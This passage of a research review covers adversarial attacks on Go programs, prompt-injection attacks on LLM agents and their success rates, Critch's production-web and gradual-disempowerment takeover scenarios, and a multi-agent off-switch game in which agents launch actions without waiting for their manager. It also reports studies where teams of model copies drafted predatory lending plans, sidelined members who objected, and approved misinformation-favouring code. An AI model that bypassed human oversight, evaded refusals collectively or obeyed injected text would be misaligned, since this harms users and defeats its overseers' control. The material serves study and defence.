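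The best-known version gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it too.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three targeted defences could fix this, training new adversaries against each. They considered Go a favourable case for defence because the programs are extremely strong, an attacker can only make legal moves, and there is no basic conflict between playing well and resisting attack. The table shows how often the new adversaries won when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move. KataGo needs only about 64 to be superhuman.

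| Defence | Wins for the new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on positions from earlier attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then a defender | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did help. The version of KataGo trained on attack positions never lost to the original adversary. The program from the nine-round contest beat all the earlier adversaries, and searching more helped it resist some new ones. One new adversary won 81% of games when this program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Still, an attacker didn't need as much computing power for training as its target. The adversary that won 42% of games had used 26% as much.

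Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring strategy. People find the differences subtle and no version much harder to defend against than another, but the programs didn't generalise from one version to the next. Because a different network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake. Manheim had also warned that self-play can reinforce a program's errors, because the feedback depends on the same faulty model.

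A program that resists an old attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a new one. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined two kinds of network and cut the original adversary's success rate from 70% to 24% in games that started from ring positions, but they didn't train a new adversary against the combined network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, at a lower search setting than in the table, but lost 78% to an adversary trained specifically against it.

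It is unclear whether today's programs are still vulnerable. The most recent network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The KataGo project has since released stronger networks, including two in March and April 2026, but no published test seems to cover them. KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July, but only with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Many experts had said beforehand that even one win would be a success for him.

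The problem also occurs in games other than Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods for training agents to play the fighting game *Street Fighter*. For every competitive method tested, an opponent trained to exploit the agents learned to beat them more than half the time.

These results show that present methods leave strong agents exploitable, but they don't show that exploitation is unavoidable. For Go, the minimax theorem implies that an unexploitable strategy exists. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. The difficulty is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences in their nine-round contest. They also suggest methods that look for weaknesses during training, and defences that keep updating while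 the program is in use.

### Malicious instructions in what an agent reads

Language-model agents face a wider range of attacks than Go programs, because they act on emails, web pages and messages that anyone can write. A prompt injection tries to use such content to make an agent do something its principal doesn't want. The usual defence is to separate instructions from data, so that the agent obeys its user and treats everything else as information.

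In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that this separation can't work in general. Suppose an employee's agent receives a request for a travel refund, with a note that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay only if the approval is real. If it trusts the note, it can be tricked, but an agent that ignores all such notes will reject real approvals.

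Their theorem concerns an action that is appropriate in one situation but inappropriate in another, which an attacker has made look exactly the same. An agent that can't tell the two situations apart must act with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore falls for the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, an agent that pays 80% of refund requests with such notes pays 80% of the fraudulent ones and refuses 20% of the real ones.

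The theorem holds for any agent, however intelligent, but only when the two situations look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't prove that such pairs exist in every setting. If the agent can ask the head of department or check a digital signature, the ambiguity may disappear. They expect ambiguity to remain common for fully autonomous agents, because attackers can keep inventing new contexts and each check covers only some of them. This supports the "may" in their title better than the "always". An agent doesn't need to recognise every false story if it can check the one fact that a payment depends on, though the check takes time and may require a person.

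Some current defences also worked poorly in their experiments. Two classifiers designed to detect injections did little or no better than chance at distinguishing false claims of authority from harmless requests. In another test, an attacking model repeatedly revised its emails to get an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message that its user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. However, the assistant was instructed not to use the simplest check, which is to ask the user before sending.

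Targeted training can make an agent's judgement worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with a version trained to resist prompt injections. When the user had authorised only tasks such as summarising emails, the original model sent an unauthorised reply in about half the cases, and the trained version in more than 85%.

Clearer instructions helped in a test with no attacker, where a colleague's email combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of scenarios, but in none when the user stated that messages to outsiders needed approval. The same rule cut GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

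*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to each defence, reports similar results for detectors. A designer can train a detector on the latest attacks, but the attacker can then search for new ones that get through. The strongest defences it tested, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the details of an action may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, if an agent can only pay accounts from its user's own list, an email can't make it pay a stranger. The restriction also stops it from paying a genuine new supplier until the user adds the account, which is the kind of drawback that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe.

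Großmann cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument as evidence that monitoring can't reliably detect harm. He also cites a proof that, for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts apart from harmless ones. These results count against relying on filters alone, but a designer can still limit what an agent can do after it reads a harmful prompt.

### Trust and suspicion

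An agent that relies on other agents also has to decide whom to believe. In August 2026, Anthropic published two tests of this that make opposite demands on an agent.

In one experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. On the route task, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62% as the scout's rate of lying increased, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

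The other test gave four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

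The weaker groups scored below the 50% they would have got by tossing one coin for the whole group, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer. Too much suspicion may not be the only cause. Anthropic notes that in human groups, people often fail to mention facts that only they know, or don't insist on them once the others seem to agree.

Anthropic argues that making an agent generally more suspicious would help it resist the lying scout but make it more likely to dismiss a colleague who holds the decisive fact. Making it more trusting would have the opposite effects. If an agent believes each unsupported report with probability *p*, it accepts a share *p* of the lies and rejects a share 1 − *p* of the truths, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem.

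But an agent can do better by being suspicious of reports that others contradict while staying open to those that others merely haven't confirmed. Other scouts contradicted the liar, whereas nobody contradicted the colleague with the decisive fact, since the others didn't have it. Mythos 5's strong results in both tests suggest that better judgement can reduce both kinds of error.

Neither test included a liar who claimed to hold a decisive fact that nobody else could check. The listener would need other evidence, such as the speaker's past record, to tell such a liar from the honest colleague. Anthropic points out that people have reputations to lose and courts to appeal to, while agents usually have neither.

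## Would competition undermine agents that are aligned with their principals?

Checking whom to trust takes time, so an owner whose agent does it may lose business to a rival whose agent doesn't. If many owners make their agents less careful in response, competition could cause agents that once served their principals well to serve them less well. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that such pressure could even drive humanity extinct without any single person, company or AI system being the cause.

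Critch calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front picks the route and the rest follow. It may even be easier to keep one walker away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading that one person.

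Critch thinks the same may be true of competition between companies. Aligning or shutting down one AI system wouldn't stop the process, and might be harder than changing the structure around it. In effect, he is claiming that the failure is structural. The process continues through a feedback loop in which competition rewards faster ways of producing things and eliminates slower ones, including human workers. Critch doesn't think all such processes are bad. He supports a proposal to have regulators compete to find solutions to AI risks, which might help regulation keep pace with the technology.

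### The production web

Critch illustrates the argument with a story. Technology companies release software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated firms, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, trade with one another faster than human-run firms can. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, and they replace nearly all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

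People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to convince a court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve humanity. By the time everyone understands that the companies no longer do, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. Production then gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

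Critch retells the story with different details, and humanity dies out in every version. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and regulators demand more reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules and the stricter countries have to follow. In a fast version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency start covering the Earth with factories early in their second year. Critch concludes that we need to reduce competitive pressure as well as give each agent strong preferences against human extinction.

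The variations are weaker evidence of a structural failure than they seem, because they change who does which job and in what order but leave the companies' objectives much the same. Those objectives are opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business. The story would illustrate a structural failure only if, in some version, every company faithfully pursued what its owners wanted and people still died out.

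### Are the companies misaligned?

Alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano raised this objection in the comments on the post. Kosoy thought the management software was not aligned with its owners, which is the ordinary single-agent problem. She accepted that systems aligned with different users might interact badly, but she didn't see that in the story.

Christiano asked how a company could stop aiming to benefit its shareholders if every machine in it had that aim. An aligned company would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as other companies work to secure electricity. Its automated chief executive would explain the danger to the board and ask for help.

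Critch asked Kosoy whether she was inferring misalignment from the outcome alone or could point to a particular bad decision. He then described how an AI chief executive could fail its board through steps the board approved. At first, the AI meets the board regularly so that the board can correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they don't reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one.

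Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree and thinks these boards give up some of it for speed. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees but still called the system misaligned. He sees it as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent, because it keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants.

Another commenter noted that companies already aim to raise their share price, which isn't the same as benefiting their shareholders. A system could therefore improve the metric its board sets and still fail the shareholders, who have other needs, such as breathable air.

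Critch also argued that it is dangerous to treat nearly perfect alignment as perfect. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is not. The result is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or practically zero. If 0.9999 is the chance that each decision is safe, this is the chance of avoiding disaster over a million decisions, assuming that failures are independent and that every one of them is fatal. Other assumptions give very different results.

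| Assumption about the failures | Chance of avoiding disaster over a million decisions |
|---|---|
| Independent, all fatal | About 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Independent, 1 in 100 fatal | 37% |
| Independent, 1 in 10,000 fatal | 99% |
| Either every decision fails or none does | 99.99% |

The risk therefore depends mainly on how often someone can catch and repair a mistake. This supports Critch's argument in one respect, because the boards in his scenario give up meetings that are a chance to make repairs.

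### How strong is the selection?

Critch expects that organisations whose only plan is to acquire more resources will tend to beat those that also value things like good relationships between parents and children. Christiano thinks this would happen very slowly, because people who care about human welfare can also invest most of what they have. In his example, the average owner saves 99% of their income and one owner saves only 95%. That owner's share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

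He didn't show the calculation. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the loss is smaller. The owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so the owner's share falls by 31%. The share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28-million-fold. Either way, selection is weak. At 3% growth a year, it takes about 310 years for an economy to grow 10,000-fold, and the owner who saved less would still be thousands of times richer than at the start.

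But the example assumes that everyone earns the same return on what they save. In Critch's story, companies without human oversight win because they act faster, which could raise their return. The next table shows what happens to an owner whose wealth grows more slowly than the rest of the economy. For example, a 10% reduction in the growth rate means 2.7% a year instead of 3%.

| Reduction in growth rate | Part of the original share left after 10,000-fold growth |
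|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 4% | 69% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano's conclusion holds if keeping human values reduces growth by a few percent, but if it halves growth, the careful owners almost disappear. Neither he nor Critch had data on how much growth a company loses by keeping people in charge.

Critch agreed that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run, but worried about an early period in which careless organisations gain small advantages that add up. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group promotes more efficient business practices that ignore those values. The change is too gradual to alarm either culture's leaders, but it makes that culture more productive, and the other eventually has to copy it.

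Christiano asked why this group would beat people who care about human welfare but still invest for the future. Critch replied that those people could often gain influence most easily by copying the group's methods or investing in them. He added that organisations with one simple goal, such as maximising production, may cooperate more easily than those with complicated human values.

Christiano didn't think the companies in the story would cooperate like this, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals for free would lose ground to one that charged for them. Critch answered that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. That is true, but companies aligned with their owners could make the same deal, so it doesn't explain why the misaligned ones would win.

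Christiano also noted that taxes typically move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this kind of competition would take away. He thought competition was more likely to do harm through war or insecure property rights, for instance in a race to claim resources in space.

### Would governments step in?

Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the discussion, argued that a few governments could stop the process. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of more than $130 trillion worldwide. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries over threats much smaller than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming disaster,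 leaders would learn that they would die along with everyone else. There would be few enough of them to make a deal, and their countries could bear a large economic cost and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

An example shows why the number of decision-makers matters. Suppose 20 companies can each raise their profits by 5% by ending meetings between their AI systems and their boards. Each company that does so adds an independent 1% risk of a disaster that destroys them all. If only one company ends its meetings, it can expect 1.05 × 0.99, or about 104%, of its previous profit, so it goes ahead. If all 20 do the same and their gains cancel out, each can expect only 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

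Now suppose two governments each control ten of these companies. A government that lets all ten end their meetings can expect 1.05 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 95%, of what it had, so it holds back even without a treaty. But if the gain were 20% instead of 5%, perhaps because of a military advantage, a government acting alone could expect about 109% and would take the risk.

Shulman accepted that his argument could fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) reaches a similar view after a discussion with readers, suggesting that humanity could survive with several superintelligent systems, provided that only a handful exist and a few governments control them.

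Critch was less confident that the United States and China would avoid a race to the bottom. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and no more than about a 3% chance that a single power would take over. Shulman thought the two countries might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but probably wouldn't. He held that competition is dangerous mainly because it leads people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom, so aligning each agent reasonably well would remove most of the danger.

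Critch's post also describes a "flash war", in which two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks and automatically retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. If people monitor for attacks instead but have orders to retaliate, a false alarm has the same result.

Another commenter changed this story to meet Shulman's objection. In the new version, the military systems are loyal but poor at bargaining. They recommend commitments to retaliate instantly because they believe this is the safest policy, and their leaders agree. Neither side knows how determined the other is, and Fearon blames this kind of private information for wars between rational states. The commitments lead to a war that moves too fast for the leaders to stop, or that the leaders think their systems can fight better than they could themselves.

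Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems so bad at them. An AI system powerful enough for this role should be able to forecast the risk and warn its leaders. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system do well in many other fields and wrongly assume it was good at this one too, especially if they were rushing to deploy it. Overconfident military bureaucracies are a precedent.

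This story is better evidence than the production web that loyalty isn't enough, because both systems try throughout to do what their leaders want. But a system that knew the limits of its own judgement could have prevented the war, so a more competent agent is part of the solution.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) broadens this argument to explain how people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. It cites a later version of the production web as earlier work on the same risk. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. AI could remove that dependence, and people's ability to steer the systems would then weaken too.

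In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies mostly make things that people want because people earn money by working and then spend it. If AI systems do the work instead, most people lose their income and much of their influence over what the economy produces.

Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar to happen to governments. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Today's rulers also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, whereas automated forces might not refuse.

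Attempts to fix one of these systems can weaken another. A government could tax AI profits and share them out, but people would then depend on the state for income when the state no longer depended on them. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Refusing to take part is also risky, because a company that keeps strict human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on people for defence may fall behind its rivals.

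Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". This is easier to believe here than in the production web, because most of the people who lose out are not the principals of the systems that replace them. An agent that serves a company's owners perfectly has no reason to protect the wages of workers elsewhere. In the milder version of the scenario, people may even grow richer while their influence shrinks. (Kulveit and colleagues also use "alignment" for how well a whole society satisfies what people want, which no single agent's loyalty to its principal could guarantee.)

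In the extreme version, nearly everyone, including people who once owned the machines, loses control and may be unable to afford food. This again raises Christiano's question of why those owners' agents didn't protect them. Even loyal agents may be unable to preserve their owners' position. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. This example also counts against Christiano's savings calculation, which assumes that owners keep their property and earn the same return as everyone else.

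Critch has become more pessimistic. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AI with human-level general abilities and die out as a result, most likely between about 2030 and 2050. This estimate is his judgement and isn't based on a model of how fast competition would lead to that outcome.

Other researchers have also begun to treat the scenario as a multi-agent problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by several agents. According to the paper, much of the risk management will happen after the systems exist, by managing how society adopts them and making sure people's needs are met.

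Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback loops that make disempowerment worse, as if people would not organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

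Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong protections for workers and might soften the shock, while the Chinese government could use its control over the economy to intervene. Particular decisions can also have lasting effects, as when an 1846 Act of Parliament settled a long dispute over the width of Britain's railway tracks. If choices like this can redirect an entire industry, the outcome may depend more on who makes them than Critch's term "agent-agnostic" implies. A later review of Critch's post similarly argues that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

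These objections weaken the claim that the process is robust, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička admits that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss protest and worry that AI surveillance could let a state shut it down before it had any effect. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can withstand competition from the rest. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

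### Where the two sides differ

Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange between Critch and his critics for the *Alignment Newsletter*, judged that the production web needs failures of both coordination and alignment. Fixing either one, or making it much less severe, would make the story implausible. Critch agreed. He therefore accepts that well-aligned companies could avoid the disaster, and his argument is about whether boards would choose to build such companies and keep them aligned. On this reading, the social dilemma is between the principals who choose the agents.

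How tempting that choice is depends on how much effort alignment takes. Christiano had noticed that the story seemed to conflict with Critch's earlier view that companies deploying a technology care about reliability above almost everything else. Critch replied that companies need only enough reliability to gain an edge, which may be less than humanity needs to survive. One commenter suggested that the two men were imagining different kinds of board meetings. If a small team can correct an automated chief executive in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and competition stops the board from correcting it. If the corrections take a large part of the effort that went into training the system, it was badly misaligned to begin with.

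The two sides also differ on whether principals can bargain. Shulman relies on a few governments with honest advisers, while Critch envisions many boards that can't easily make agreements and a change too gradual to prompt leaders to negotiate. Critch wants more technical research on cooperation. Christiano expects aligned AI systems to face much the same coordination problems as people, and Kosoy thinks it plausible that aligned systems could work out how to cooperate themselves. Shulman and Critch could both be right at different stages. Companies might quietly give up oversight for years before a dramatic threat brings governments together, and the governments' agreement would then have to restore that oversight.

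The dispute over what counts as misalignment is partly about words. As with the booksellers, the answer depends on what the board asked for in advance. If it asked for speed and accepted a stated risk of losing control, and the system stays within that risk, the remedy is an agreement between boards. If it also told the system never to make itself impossible to shut down, and the system disobeys once nobody is checking, then Christiano is right and the remedy is a better agent.

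## Do the safety properties of single agents carry over to teams of them?

To keep control of its AI agents, a company needs them to be corrigible. A corrigible agent lets people change its plans or switch it off. If the company runs several agents, testing each one alone is enough only if corrigibility composes, meaning that a group is corrigible whenever every member is.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) introduced the standard single-agent model, in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person to approve or forbid the action, or switch itself off. The action is worth the same to the agent and the person, but only the person knows how much. Suppose the agent thinks an advertising campaign is equally likely to earn 2 or lose 1. Launching it at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the agent waits, a manager who never makes mistakes will approve the campaign only if it is profitable, so waiting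 is worth 1 on average. The agent therefore waits, because the manager knows whether the campaign is profitable and it doesn't.

Real managers make mistakes. In the model, a manager approves a campaign worth *u* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 1, the manager approves a campaign worth 1 only 73% of the time. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that an agent whose belief about the campaign's value is normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, will still wait for the manager's decision if μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ and β both equal to 1, the upper limit is 0.5. An agent that expects the campaign to earn more than that launches without asking, because it expects the manager's mistakes to lose more value than its own.

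### Two corrigible agents that don't wait

In the main example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control one ad for the same firm and answer to the same manager. Launching an ad means overriding the manager's off switch. Both agents want to maximize the firm's profit. If both ads run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, and the profit is the weighted average of what each ad would earn alone. Each agent expects its own ad to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the profit the first agent expects, then the profit the second expects.

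| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48, so each is corrigible alone. But when both are on, both launch in the only equilibrium without random choices. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other ad, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. When the second agent launches, the first agent's ad replaces 40% of a campaign that the first agent considers bad. The first agent expects this to add 0.38 to the profit, with a variance of only 0.32, and the limit for waiting falls to 0.16.

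Both agents would expect more profit if they both waited (0.39 and 0.40) than they do in equilibrium (−0.10 and 0.10). Improving the first agent so that it always waits can fix this, because the second would then do slightly better by waiting too. Making this change only to the second agent would not fix it, because the first would still expect more from launching (0.41) than from waiting (0.39), and so would launch.

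The result applies to agents that accept correction because they calculate that it is beneficial. If every agent in a team followed a strict rule against bypassing the manager, the team would wait regardless of what the agents believed. The result also depends on the manager being fallible. If the manager always picked the most profitable option, waiting would never be worse than launching early, because the manager could still choose any outcome that an early launch would have produced.

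Agrawal and colleagues assume that the agents decide at the same time, cannot communicate, and know each other's beliefs. Each agent in the example therefore knows that the other disagrees about both ads, but keeps its own estimate. If the agents averaged their estimates for each ad, both would expect each ad to break even and would prefer to wait.

Corrigibility does carry over to teams when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, as might be true of ads with separate budgets and separate customers. The other agent's choice then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it doesn't affect which is best. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because a small departure from it breaks the guarantee. Suppose running both ads earns an extra 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own ad now expects to add 0.55, which is over the limit of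 0.5, so it stops waiting. Any such bonus breaks the guarantee, but agents well inside the limit still wait. An agent that expects 0.1 from its own ad, for example, would expect to add only 0.25.

An earlier version of the paper has a two-principal example that resembles the flash war in Critch's post. Two countries' cyber-defence systems get 6 each if both wait for human approval and 3 each if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if its members prefer to wait, or are indifferent, in every equilibrium. This pair fails that test, though it might well wait in practice.

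### One model against a team of its copies

These examples prove that a group can lose a safety property that all its members have, but they don't show how often this happens with real models. Shen and colleagues measured something similar for ethics, defined as adherence to the developer's published rules, by comparing single models with teams of copies.

Ten of the 12 tasks went to a simulated consultancy, in which agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another, and the agent acting as communications director wrote the final proposal. Each task was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or person. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single model a list of the same roles and asked it to simulate the team's discussion before writing its proposal.

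For the other two tasks, a project manager split a programming job among several coding agents, which needed one another's approval for their work. One job was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5%. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

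The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's for Claude Opus 4.1, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Difference in business score | Difference in ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (10 tasks) | +0.55 | −0.48 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 |

In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. It mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of minorities who extended their loans or paid late fees. In a sample run, the single agent refused to target these customers and suggested loans that would help people build a credit history. The team proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and offering them loans designed for repeated refinancing. It also recommended preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

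On the original ethics scale of 1 to 7, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team across the consultancy tasks. Part of this gap came from refusals, which scored 6.86 on average and were more common when the model worked alone. After Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points. The full proposals that the single agent did write were usually much less harmful than the team's.

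### Lost constraints and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and identified two main reasons the teams did worse. One was that dividing a task dropped any constraint that nobody had written into the subtasks. Agents with a broad role in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, but those that only searched the web or projected revenue didn't consider them. A single agent worked on the whole problem. In the news task, 30 of 50 single-agent programs combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 team programs relied on a language model alone.

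In one news run, a team member wrote documentation saying that the system would minimise misinformation. Another wrote a formula that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. The formula would make sense for choosing which articles to send to fact-checkers, so this may have been a misunderstanding rather than a decision to spread falsehoods. Shen and colleagues accept that a lack of skill can also cause ethical failures.

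The other cause was that objections had little effect. Some consultancy agents warned their colleagues by email that a plan was unethical. The colleagues ignored the warnings and then stopped including those agents in their emails. They did the same to agents that refused to take part, so the agent writing the proposal heard mainly from willing agents.

A team can get around refusals like this even if its members are as careful as the single agent. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 60% of the time, and a team of five copies goes ahead if at least one is willing. If the copies decide independently, the team refuses only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If any member could veto the request, the team would refuse about 99% of the time.

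Agents that stayed involved often softened their objections to be helpful. They added a caveat or a compliance plan to a harmful proposal, where a single agent would have dropped the idea. Reviewers in the software teams were also too accommodating. One agent devised a test script that favoured misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make each agent less careful, because each assumes that another is checking.

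The researchers also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with different reporting lines and contact lists. These arrangements had little effect on ethics scores. The share of agents told to ignore ethics had a much larger effect.

### Who speaks first

The arrangement of the agents mattered far more in an experiment by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. Four copies of a model judged 5,760 invented credit applications, with one copy each acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each saw what the earlier ones had said, and the last one made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders.

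With a small model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to over 95% depending only on the order in which the agents spoke. With a much larger model, the range was 14 percentage points. Elsewhere, the paper gives wider ranges of 59 points for small models and at least 21 for large ones. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. The paper says the effect of speaking order strengthens with larger models, but both sets of figures show a narrower range for them.

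Early speakers may matter because later ones defer to them. Agents based on large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors, while agents based on small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20%. High agreement doesn't prove deference, since copies of a good model with the same facts may reach the same conclusion independently. The effect of speaking order is better evidence of deference, because independent judgements wouldn't depend on who spoke first.

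When the four agents voted separately and another copy of the model made the final decision, order no longer mattered. But with the smallest model, this last agent approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. The gap in approval rates between ethnic groups shrank only because the system approved almost everyone. A larger model in the same role approved 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit.

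The results on arrangement may differ because the tasks differ. In a chain, the first agent to speak influences all the others and no agent can return to an earlier step, whereas the consultancy's agents exchanged emails over several rounds. Order dependence isn't in itself a safety failure. A lender might reasonably want its risk manager to speak first, and the experiment doesn't establish which approval rate was right.

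### Following the majority

Agents may also follow one another when they all speak as equals. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using groups of 50 copies of a model and pairs of opposing opinions, such as gun rights and gun control. At each step, they picked one copy at random, showed it the opinions of all the others, and asked which opinion it supported. The copies had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers repeated this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

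A simple formula fitted nearly all the results. Let *m* be the share of the group that supports opinion A minus the share that supports B. The probability that a copy chooses A is then

½[1 + tanh(*c*(*m* + *b*))]

where *c* measures how strongly the model follows the majority and *b* measures its own bias towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

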